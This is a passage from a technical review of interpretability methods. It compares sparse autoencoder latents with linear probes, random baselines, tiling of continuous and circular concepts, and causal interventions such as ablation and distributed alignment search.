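The close match between 0.704 and 0.702 is weaker evidence against the trained SAE than it looks, because only the decoder was frozen. A latent's activation depends on its encoder weights, which were still trained, so the latent could learn to detect something real. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for a test of detection. Its scores are lower, but they keep between 62% and 75% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Random directions therefore provide much of what a single-latent score measures.

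Korznikov and colleagues attribute the frozen encoders' performance to the size of the dictionary, since with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance. But chance alone probably doesn't explain it. If activations varied equally in all directions, the best of 73,728 random directions would predict a concept with an R² of about 0.01, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 54%. The frozen encoders did much better, likely because activations vary a lot along the directions that separate topics or languages, so many random directions pick up part of the difference.

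Training does help, since the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on this test across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, even with only three seeds each. The gaps were wider at layer 19 than at layer 12. A researcher can still claim a local code if the best latent clearly beats the best latent from a random dictionary of the same size on the same concept, but an accuracy of 0.70 without that baseline is weak evidence.

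Reading a latent's most active examples does not establish whether the network uses that latent's direction. Korznikov and colleagues predicted activations from a language model's descriptions of the latents, as Chiaburu and colleagues had done for image models. The predictions were right 90% of the time for a trained BatchTopK SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen version, whose latents included one for words that express kindness. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 70%. A random direction can evidently respond to a recognisable group of texts even if the network does not use that direction for them.

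### Does repetition solve the problem?

Training many dictionaries with different seeds, widths and designs can show that the dictionary isn't the reason no latent predicts the concept, but only if the dictionaries fail independently of one another.

Suppose that local and distributed codes are equally likely before any test, that a distributed concept never gets a good latent, and that a local concept lacks one 75% of the time, the minimum share in SynthSAEBench. Finding no good latent in one dictionary then raises the probability of a distributed code from 50% to only 57%. Failing to find one in four dictionaries would raise it to 76% if the dictionaries missed local concepts independently, but only to 57% if they always missed the same ones.

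SAEs trained from different seeds seem to share many of their failures. In SynthSAEBench, the average F1 of most designs varied too little across five seeds to show in the plots, and every run scored well below the probes. Absorption lowers the training loss, so it should recur across seeds whenever a specific concept implies a general one. In the experiment with 3,200 concepts, the SAEs found mostly the common ones when frequencies varied, so a rare concept would probably be missing whatever the seed.

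Narrow dictionaries cause feature hedging, while wide ones cause feature splitting and absorption. If a concept has one imprecise latent in a narrow dictionary and several precise latents with low recall in a wide one, this pattern is more likely to come from the dictionaries than from the network. But no width avoids both kinds of fault, and the best width differs between concepts.

Different dictionary designs are not independent tests, because all of them are trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few directions. When Korznikov and colleagues made all concepts equally common, three of four designs had no latents for the concepts and the fourth had latents for nearly all of them, so a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. Researchers also can't rely on reconstruction to pick the best design. In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction,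 as they had in SAEBench. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, reconstructed best but had poor latents. With more superposition, their reconstruction improved while their latents got worse, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between directions to fit the vectors. The top-k design that did best in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test had no clear advantage on Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

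Retraining the dictionary with new seeds is more useful for confirming a latent than for ruling one out. If a latent for the same concept keeps reappearing and outperforming random dictionaries, that is good evidence that a direction carries the concept. The random baseline has to be searched just as widely, because the best latent from twenty dictionaries is picked from twenty times as many candidates as the best latent from one.

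A more direct way to interpret a missing latent is to plant a concept whose encoding is known. Researchers could add a fixed direction to the stored activations of some inputs, with about the same frequency and strength as the real concept, and retrain the dictionary. If the new dictionary has no good latent for the planted direction, the lack of one for the real concept is only weak evidence of a distributed code. A direction added to random inputs would not be absorbed, so a fair test would add it to every input that contains any of several more specific concepts. The planted direction would then resemble a concept like "starts with S", which is present whenever the word is "sun" or "short".

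## Continuous and multi-dimensional concepts

A sparse dictionary often splits a quantity, such as a date or a temperature, across many latents, each covering a small part of its range. It can also split a structured set of values, such as the days of the week. No single latent then predicts the concept well, even if the network stores it in the simplest possible way.

### One direction, ten latents

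Suppose a network stores a quantity t, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, along a single direction. A linear probe on the raw activations predicts t with an R² of 1. A dictionary covers the same range with ten on/off latents, one for each tenth, an arrangement called tiling.

The best single latents are the two at the ends of the range. If such a latent is active on a share w of the inputs, its variance is w(1 − w) and its covariance with t has size w(1 − w)/2. The variance of t is 1/12, so

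R² = [w(1 − w)/2]² / [w(1 − w)/12] = 3w(1 − w).

For w = 0.1, this R² is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. The two latents in the middle of the range each have an R² of only 0.003. All ten together explain all the variation except that within each tenth of the range, which is 1% of the total, so their R² is 0.99.

| Latents covering the range | Best single latent, R² | All latents, R² | k90 |
|---|---|---|---|
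| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.9999 | 54 |

The network is the same in every row, so the low scores and large k90 reflect only the dictionary. The effect resembles a category splitting into subtypes, except that the pieces are ordered.

If the activation vector were just t times one direction, a single graded latent would rebuild it perfectly, and an SAE would gain nothing by tiling. Tiling becomes useful when the activation also has a fixed component that always accompanies the quantity. Suppose every date adds a fixed amount along a direction that marks it as a date, and t along another, giving the vector (1, t). Two latents, one for each direction, rebuild this exactly, but both must be active. Ten latents with directions proportional to (1, 0.05), (1, 0.15), up to (1, 0.95) need only one active at a time, and the rebuilt vector is off by at most about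 0.05. A strict limit on active latents therefore favours tiling, although a linear probe on the raw activations still reads t perfectly.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates the same effect on a circle, using SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents that are each active on one arc. Extra latents reduce the training loss only slightly, but the SAE may still use them to tile the same concept, which could leave rarer concepts without a latent.

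### The days of the week

Some concepts need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional concept irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible if they vary independently, because they are then two one-dimensional concepts. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate limits the values the other can take.

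Engels and colleagues looked for such concepts by grouping dictionary directions with high cosine similarity and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. They found circles in GPT-2 on which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century appeared in order, and circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. They expected each circle to have many latents, because two latents spanning the plane would both have to be active, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

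Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, a linear probe with one output predicts the number with an R² of only 0.66, because Sunday lies next to Monday but its number is six higher. Projecting onto Monday's direction alone doesn't identify the day either, because Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. A probe with two outputs, one for each coordinate, recovers the exact position and therefore the day.

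The outcome is different for yes/no questions. A one-output probe detects Monday perfectly with a cut-off of 0.8 along Monday's direction. It can also detect "Saturday or Sunday", but not "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because a straight line can separate only neighbouring days from the rest. If the dictionary has one latent for each day, "Monday" is localised, but its latent explains only a sixth of the variance in position around the circle.

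Researchers disagree about whether the circle of weekdays is continuous. Engels and colleagues reported that early times of day shift a day's representation towards the previous day and late times shift it towards the next, as if the circle represented time itself. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with sentences combining 22 clock times and seven days. They found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, changing the clock time moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the representations about as far.

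Gupta and colleagues also collected nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day. The activations for these excerpts formed seven clusters with empty space between them. One latent per day could therefore match divisions that already exist in the activations, whereas the ten latents for t divide a continuous range at arbitrary points. A researcher who looked only at the latents couldn't tell these cases apart.

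### Do SAEs capture curved concepts?

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts that lie on curves or curved surfaces, which they call manifolds. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent one:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the curve, and the whole group is active at every point.
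- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, and latents for different stretches are rarely active together.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping latents are active at each point, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

They first built artificial 128-dimensional vectors from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, with four shapes present in each vector. They then trained top-k SAEs with 512 latents, varying the number allowed to be active from 3 to 25. With the fewest active latents, the SAE shattered the shapes. With somewhat more, it came closest to capturing them, and with the most, it diluted them. The number of latents a concept seems to need therefore depends partly on how many the researcher allows to be active.

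Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how well increasingly large groups of latents reconstructed concepts such as colour, temperature and age. The share of variance explained levelled off only when a group had many more latents than the concept had dimensions. They conclude that these SAEs preserve the concepts' shapes, but mostly in diluted form.

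A single-latent score can be very misleading for a concept like the year. In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the last digit of the year and others carried information about the decade. Suppose an ideal dictionary had ten latents of each kind for the years 1900 to 1999. The latent for the 1990s would predict the year with an R² of 0.27, like the end latent in the tiling example. A last-digit latent would reach at most 0.003, even though it would be active for exactly the years ending in its digit. The ten decade latents would together reach 0.99, and adding the last-digit latents would raise this to 1.

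Curved concepts may also explain some of the differences between training runs. Many sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well, so two SAEs can have different latents but preserve the same shape. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that the decoder directions matched poorly, but the activations on inputs from a single concept matched well. When a concept is a quantity, a latent that doesn't reappear in another dictionary is therefore weaker evidence against the concept.

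### Concepts that cover several image patches

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes an activation vector for each. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) points out that ordinary SAE training treats these patches as independent. Shuffling the patches of an image leaves the training loss unchanged, so the loss does not reward an SAE for using the same latent across an entire staircase or lawn. The latent for such an object can be inactive on patches in the middle of the object, where other latents activate instead.

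Spatial-SAE splits each patch's code into a smooth part, estimated from neighbouring patches, and a local part that explains what remains. Its loss is lower when neighbouring patches have similar smooth codes. On artificial images with known concepts, Spatial-SAE had a higher F1 than the ordinary SAE in all 300 comparisons for each of three SAE designs, and in 85% of comparisons for the fourth.

They also tested it on DINOv2, a vision model, using photographs with labelled objects. For each class, they divided the F1 of the best latent by that of a linear probe. With the top-k rule, this ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%, closing almost a fifth of the gap to the probe, but reconstruction got worse. As with the finetuned dictionary for harmful intent, the part of the gap that closed is not evidence of a distributed code. Some of the improvement may come from the extra information in neighbouring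 patches, as it did for pooled latents in language models.

### Directions, subspaces and curves in MAxBench

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of locating a concept with many values, using animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Each method represents a concept as a single direction, a set of SAE directions, a flat subspace that need not pass through zero, a mixture of Gaussian clouds or a curve.

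The benchmark tests steering, or changing a network's activations to influence its output. Appapogu and colleagues drew random points from each region, mixed them into the activations of four language models, and collected the text they produced. A good region for animals should yield text about many different animals. Another language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for relevance to the concept, fluency and adherence to the original instruction. A diversity score on the same scale measured how many different values of the concept appeared. The final score is the harmonic mean of these four scores.

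| Method | Six concepts, Gemma-3-1B | Days, Gemma-3-27B | Days, Llama-3.1-8B | Days, Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction (difference in averages) | 1.04 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Selected SAE latents | 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Subspace with offset (differences between averages) | 1.59 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Curve through all seven days | not applicable | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
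| Curve, some days withheld | not applicable | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Subspaces clearly scored higher than single directions, but this is weak evidence that the concepts need several dimensions. The subspaces had an offset at the concept's average activation, while the single directions and SAE latents had none. Removing the offset lowered the subspaces' scores in all four models, while increasing the number of dimensions from 1 to 16 made little difference. In Gemma-3-1B, even points scattered in every direction around the average scored 1.39, though this baseline did much worse in the other models.

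The evidence for curves is also mixed. The other methods were tested with some of the days missing. When the curve was tested the same way, it tied with the best subspace method in Gemma-3-27B and scored worse than it in Llama and Qwen. None of these scores measures how well a region predicts a concept, so the low score for SAE latents does not mean they would be poor detectors.

### Latents that are active much of the time

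SAEs are trained on the assumption that most concepts are absent from most inputs, but some properties, such as a token's position in its sentence, are always present. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Some researchers had regarded these latents as training faults.

One study removed the subspace spanned by dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma-2-2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When the study instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. These results suggest that the activations themselves contain directions with a dense signal.

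Sun and colleagues linked some of these directions to recognisable properties. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. A pair of latents near the output tracked how uncertain the model's prediction was. For many dense latents in early layers, whether the token was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicted activation with an AUROC of about 0.8. However, Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts.

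Many dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation is never negative, so an SAE needs two latents to cover both halves of a line through zero. If a quantity is spread evenly from −1 to 1 along one direction, the latent for the positive half predicts it with an R² of 0.80, and the pair predicts it with an R² of 1. k90 is therefore 2, even though the concept needs only one direction. For this reason, Sun and colleagues projected the activation vector onto each position latent's direction instead of using the latent's activation. SAE variants that penalise dense latents could remove the latents that best capture such properties, making the properties look distributed.

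### How to tell tiling from extra dimensions

A researcher can begin by plotting each latent's average activation against the quantity. If the latents tile the quantity, each one peaks over a limited range, and neighbouring peaks overlap or meet. Latents that are noisy copies of the quantity instead rise or fall across the whole range. These plots can identify a tiling but not the shape it covers, because latents have local peaks whether they tile a line or a circle.

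Plots also become hard to read when many latents overlap. Bhalla and colleagues therefore estimate, for each pair of latents, whether one being active makes the other more or less likely to be active, after controlling for how often each is active and for all the other latents. These links are mostly positive in a group that captures a curve, and mostly negative when the curve is shattered, because latents for different stretches exclude one another. Dilution produces a mixture, which Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama.

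The decoder directions show what shape the latents cover, but only once the researcher knows which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity of these directions. Bhalla and colleagues tested three concepts and found that this method failed to group the three main latents of each, while grouping by joint activity worked. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the directions for neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, but those for Monday and Thursday have a cosine similarity of −0.90. A method that links neighbouring directions can still group the whole circle, but it may fail if some of the latents are missing.

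The directions can also make a line look two-dimensional. In the example with the vector (1, t), the ten directions span about 40 degrees of a plane, although changing t moves the vector along only one direction. The researcher should therefore also rebuild the activations from the group and subtract their average. The centered activations form nearly a straight line for t and a ring for the days.

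A researcher can settle the question without the dictionary by training a probe on the raw activations. The researcher divides the quantity into bins, gives the probe one output per bin, and finds the rank of its weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the outputs use. With seven values and no noise, least squares gives the following ranks.

| How the network stores the seven values | Rank, raw probe | Rank, probe on seven tiling latents |
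|---|---|---|
| Along one line | 1 | 6 |
| Around a circle | 2 | 6 |
| A separate direction for each value | 6 | 6 |

The rank can be at most 6 because the seven outputs always add up to 1. With real data, noise gives almost every probe full rank, so the researcher should limit the rank to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and see where the held-out score stops rising. If one direction is enough for the raw probe but the latents have separate peaks, the dictionary has split that direction among several latents, each covering part of its range.

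The rank can exceed 1 even when the concept is a single quantity. Bhalla and colleagues describe the years as a helix, which takes up three dimensions although one number fixes each point on it. Other concepts can also raise the rank if they occur with only part of the concept's range. For example, if texts about recent years mention the internet more often, a probe for dates can also use the direction for "internet". Matching the texts on topic before fitting the probe would remove that extra direction, unless the network also uses it to represent the date.

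## Decodable, represented and used

A successful probe is not conclusive evidence that the network encodes a concept. A probe for dates that relies partly on the direction for "internet" can predict dates well without showing how the network represents them. A probe may also be able to fit almost any labels, or the concept may be easy to read from the input before the network processes it. Even if the network encodes the concept, its later layers may not use it.

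### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check on whether a probe has learned a concept or has only memorised which inputs carry which label. For a part-of-speech probe, the control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "run" might always be tagged as an adjective. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

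Held-out data does not expose this kind of memorising, because the same words occur in the training and test sentences. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and an offset can also fit any yes/no labels on 4,097 activation vectors, unless the vectors lie in some special arrangement. A score of 90% on both tasks would therefore reflect the probe's capacity more than the network's contents. The random tags in the part-of-speech study of Llama-3-8B were a control task of this kind.

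The check is less useful when every input occurs only once, as with the place names that Gurnee and Tegmark used. No probe can predict a random label for a name it has never seen, so the control score will be near chance whatever the probe has learned. High selectivity also shows only that the real labels follow some pattern in the activation vectors, and that pattern may not come from training.

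### Decoding from random networks

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, test this with untrained networks, whose weights are random. Their simulation has two concepts, each a number between −1 and 1. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves turns the two numbers into an input, which a small two-layer network processes. Once the untrained network was about 100 neurons wide, a linear probe on its activations recovered both concepts with an R² close to 1, as it did for a trained network.

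This works because each neuron of a random network computes a different curved function of the concepts. A weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth target, including the concepts, and fitting the probe finds the weights. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that the number of random features sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of concepts. It also grows when the concepts are more complicated functions of the input.

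To separate the two kinds of network, they reverse the prediction. The usual probe predicts the concepts from the activation vector x. Reverse predictivity measures how well a linear model predicts the activation vector from the concepts:

reverse R² = 1 − (mean squared error in predicting x) / (total variance of x).

In the earlier example with x₁ = c + n and x₂ = n, a probe recovers c exactly. The total variance of the two coordinates is 2 + 1 = 3, of which c accounts for 1, so the reverse R² is 0.33. If the variance of n rises to 9, the probe still recovers c exactly, but the reverse R² drops to 1/19, or about 0.05.

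These are the results for simulated networks 1,024 neurons wide:

| Network | R² of the probe | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 |

Weight decay penalizes large weights during training. A network that stored the concepts in low-variance directions of its activations would need large weights to read them out, so the penalty should push the concepts onto the directions with the most variance. The probe scores do not show whether the concepts lie in high-variance or low-variance directions.

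Random networks do not always match trained ones in practice. Kutluozen and colleagues generated cartoon scenes with four people and two animals and tried to decode their 12 position coordinates from DINOv3, a vision model with 768 numbers per activation vector. They also applied the same measures to the raw pixels of a shrunken image.

| Vectors | R² of the probe | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, trained | 0.91 | 0.19 |
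| DINOv3, random weights | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 |

Training clearly helped, but the baseline without any training was already 0.66. Another vision model, ResNet-50, did slightly better with random weights (0.95) than after training (0.93). The ridge penalty also needs to be tuned separately for the random network. With a fixed penalty, the random DINOv3 scored only 0.33, because its activations vary far less than the trained model's and the same penalty restricts the probe more. The pixel scores show that position is easier to decode from the image than from the trained network, so decoding it from the network is little evidence of what the network has computed.

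A concept can be local and still have a low reverse R². If one of 256 equally variable neurons held a concept and the others were unrelated to it, the concept would be perfectly local, but its reverse R² would be 1/256, or 0.004. Reverse R² measures how much of the activation's variance the concept explains. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that it undervalues concepts that are rare, weakly stored or in superposition, which are the concepts that sparse dictionaries are meant to find. It also gives low scores to concepts that lie on curves.

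A high reverse R² does not show that a network has learned anything. On simple images of single shapes, DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 with random weights and 0.09 after training, although decoding worked better on the trained model. Position and size account for much of the variation in such images, and the random network's activations varied along only about two directions. Comparing the reverse R² with its ceiling helps allow for such differences. The ceiling for r concepts is the variance explained by the r leading principal components, so a single concept can explain no more than the first component does.

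### What word associations can explain

For language models, a random network is a weak baseline, because even a simple method can learn a great deal from text. *World Properties without World Models* instead uses static word vectors, which record which words tend to appear near each other in a large body of text. A word has the same vector in every sentence, and the vector for a name or a story is the average of its words' vectors. No network processes the sentence, so anything a probe finds in these averages is available without computation over the context.

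The study repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's tests on the same places and historical figures. It also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article a fixed vector and so separates people or places that share a name. The table covers the names with such a vector.

| Vectors | Latitude / longitude, R² | Median error, km | Year of death, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
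| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 |

The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and come close to Llama-2 on the year of death. They have an advantage, since a language model must work out from the name alone which place or person is meant. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the two data sets. Llama-2's median error on places is still less than a third of theirs.

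*World Properties without World Models* found a similar result for emotions. Averaged word vectors separated each of twelve emotions from the rest, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.88, in stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion. Researchers had used their probes' success on such stories to argue that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions as concepts rather than words. But a story that avoids the word "grief" can still use words associated with funerals. The scores are not directly comparable with Claude's because the original stories are not public, and the word vectors were tested on stories that another researcher had generated with the same instructions.

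The comparison with word vectors weakens the claim that a good probe has found a map or a timeline that the model itself built. It does not show that language models fail to encode place or emotion, since word vectors also encode them in the sense that a linear rule can extract them.

It also suggests another way to get a strong probe alongside weak latents. Guessing that each place lies at the average position of its country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. If a dictionary had one perfect latent per country and no other information about location, a probe on all the latents would reach the same scores, but a single country latent would do badly. For example, the latent for a country that held 2% of the places and lay two standard deviations north of the average would have an R² for latitude of (0.02/0.98) × 2², or about 0.08. Latitude would look like a distributed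 concept, even though the network had a local code for countries and no code for latitude.

Llama-2's activations seem to contain somewhat more information about a place's location than which country it is in. After the study removed everything from the activations that a linear model could predict from the country, a new probe still ordered places within countries, with a correlation of about 0.55 for latitude. But no method, including the language models, could predict the coordinates of places on a continent that was missing from the training data.

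### Removing and rewriting latents

A probe measures what a researcher can read from the activations. To find out whether the network reads the same thing, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues made three kinds of change to PolarBERT's sparse code:

- **Removal (ablation):** They set a latent to zero, decoded the rest of the code into an activation vector and passed it on to the output.
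- **Writing:** They replaced a latent's value with one from a different kind of event, for example a clean event's value in an event dominated by auxiliary pulses.
- **Rescaling:** They multiplied the latent's value by a series of factors and recorded the output for each.

Removing a latent tests whether the output depends on it, while writing values into it tests whether it can shift the output in a particular direction. Either change also distorts the activation vector, so its effect means little without a comparison. For each removal, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore also removed, one at a time, 20 other latents that were active about as often. For each writing test, they wrote the same values into other latents. They counted a latent as causal for the predicted direction only if removing it raised the error by at least 0.05° and by clearly more than removing the controls did.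 The effect also had to be stronger on events that had the concept than on those that lacked it.

If removing one latent has no effect, the network may still use the concept. Suppose two latents are exact copies and the output depends on the larger of them. Setting either one to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero removes the signal. If the output depends on the average of 20 noisy copies, removing one changes the output by about a twentieth, which is easy to miss. A null result for a single latent is therefore expected if the concept is redundant or distributed. With an SAE, other active latents may also supply part of the removed direction, as the latent for "short" did for "starts with S". Researchers have to remove whole families of related latents too.

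For event quality, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed two families of latents separately. The clean family contains 194 latents that become less active as the share of auxiliary pulses rises, and the auxiliary family contains 135 that become more active. The researchers left latent 973 out of the clean family because it is important for reconstruction.

### The same latents under two output heads

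PolarBERT's direction head computes the predicted direction from the final activation vector alone, so no information can bypass an intervention on that vector. Removing latent 640, the best latent for clean events, raised the angular error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for the controls. Replacing the whole activation vector with its average moved the prediction by 56°.

Removing all 194 latents of the clean family changed the error by only −0.02°, whereas removing a matched set of 194 other latents typically raised it by more than 7°. Writing clean values into auxiliary-dominated events, or the reverse, also had no more effect than the controls. The direction head seems to hardly use event quality, either through one latent or through many.

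However, small changes in the predictions have little effect on the average error. If a prediction is 10° off and moves by 1° in a random direction, the error is about as likely to fall as to rise, and on average it rises by only about 0.02°. These tests therefore rule out large effects more firmly than small ones.

In one of the four dictionaries, removing the clean family did change the output, by about 10°. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues attribute this to a latent that the reconstruction depends on, similar to latent 973. Zeroing latent 973 raises the error by 15° on bright, clean events, but raising it above its natural value also makes the predictions worse, so the head doesn't treat a higher value as more brightness. The latent seems to keep the activation vector within the range that the head can handle. In the dictionary with the 10° change, two latents share this role, and the rule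 for defining the family apparently excluded only one of them. Removing that dictionary's best clean latent alone changed the error by just −0.039°, which fits this explanation. A large effect can therefore come from general damage to the activation vector rather than from losing the concept the family is named after.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head on the same activation vectors, without changing the rest of PolarBERT. This uncertainty head estimates the error in the predicted direction. It outputs the natural logarithm of one plus the estimated error in degrees, so an increase of 0.31 in the output multiplies one plus the error by e⁰·³¹, or about 1.36.

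| Latents removed | Direction head: change in error | Uncertainty head: change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Best clean latent (640) | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| Clean family (194 latents) | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| Auxiliary latent (195) | 0.00° | −0.06 |
| Auxiliary family (135 latents) | −0.01° | −0.09 |

The uncertainty head predicts larger errors when the signs of a clean event are missing, as it should. The best clean latent and both families had larger effects than the controls in all four dictionaries, but the auxiliary latent did so in only one of the three dictionaries that had one. The clean family had about two and a half times the effect of latent 640 alone, so testing only the best latent here would have detected the dependence but underestimated it.

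Whether a network uses a concept therefore depends on which component takes the activations as input, since the two tests use the same latents and differ only in the head. The interventions can detect a dependence, as they did for the second head, so their null results for the first head are more convincing.

It doesn't show that PolarBERT itself uses event quality, though. The researchers added the uncertainty head afterwards and trained it with labels, much like a probe, and a linear model performed about equally well. Earlier layers of PolarBERT might use event quality, for instance to weight each pulse, but interventions on the final vector cannot detect this. Tests on earlier layers can also miss information that the model uses. Removing the latent for an event's depth at layer 2 changed the error by only 0.006°, but later layers can still get the depth from the vectors of the individual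 pulses.

An unused concept can remain in the activations because an earlier task required it. PolarBERT first learned to predict an event's total charge, among other things, and then its direction. A linear probe for total charge had an R² of 0.997 after the first stage and still 0.960 after the second.

The dictionary could also have been unsuitable for finding what the direction head uses. To test this, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained four more dictionaries to preserve the head's output. Two were trained only for this, and their best latent for bright, clean events had an AUROC of only 0.53. The other two were also trained to reconstruct the activation vector, and their best latents reached 0.87 and 0.88. In all four, removing certain latents changed the predicted direction, but none of those latents matched a physical concept on the researchers' list. The same activations can therefore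 seem to have a local code for clean events or none, depending on the dictionary's training objective.

### Searching for a causal subspace

Removing latents can test only the directions in the dictionary. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues use to match an algorithm's variables to parts of the activation vector, has no such restriction. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with an intermediate variable that the network might compute.
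2. The network processes two inputs, a base and a source, and the method stores both activation vectors.
3. The method rotates both vectors, copies a few coordinates from the source into the base, and rotates the result back.
4. The network continues from the altered vector, and the method compares the output with what the algorithm would return if its variable had the source's value.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation over many pairs of inputs so that the two outputs agree more often, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

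The small network that checks whether x₁ and x₂ are both 1 shows why the rotation matters. It adds the values of its two neurons, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. The base input is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which gives neuron values of −0.34 and 0.94. The source input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, which gives 0.60 and 1.28. Taking x₁ from the source should change the output to "yes", since both inputs would then be 1. But copying the first neuron's value gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is still "no". If the method first undoes the 20-degree rotation, the base values become (0, 1) and the source values become (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28). The result is now 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the output is "yes".

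Geiger and colleagues score a rotation by the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. In the first layer of the network that compares "w equals x" with "y equals z", the best rotation scored 1.00. A search through groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the closest approximation to the rotation that kept each neuron whole reached 0.73. So the two variables occupy separate subspaces but are mixed across the neurons. Probe and latent scores alone could not have shown this, because they do not show which parts of the activation vector affect the output. In the third layer, the learned rotation scored about 0.50, which is chance on this task, presumably because the network has already merged the two variables into its answer.

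Like a probe, this search can succeed even on a network that has not learned the task. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance. It found nothing in small ones, but when the layer had far more neurons than the 16 input numbers, it found rotations that changed the output as predicted more often than chance. A wide random layer has so many directions that some of them will produce roughly the predicted changes. The search therefore needs an untrained network of the same size as a baseline, and new inputs for scoring. The scores above are the best of three runs on the training pairs, so they are somewhat inflated.

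Finding a single causal direction also doesn't always show how a network stores information. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues calculated how strongly each head responds to a tiny step in every direction of the activation space. For the uncertainty head, one direction accounted for 78% of the total response. It matched no single latent and was closest to the direction of the probe for the size of the error. But a head that outputs one number and behaves almost linearly will respond mainly along one direction however the network stores the information, just as a linear probe always returns a single direction. The result therefore does not establish that PolarBERT stores the expected error on one direction that the dictionary missed.
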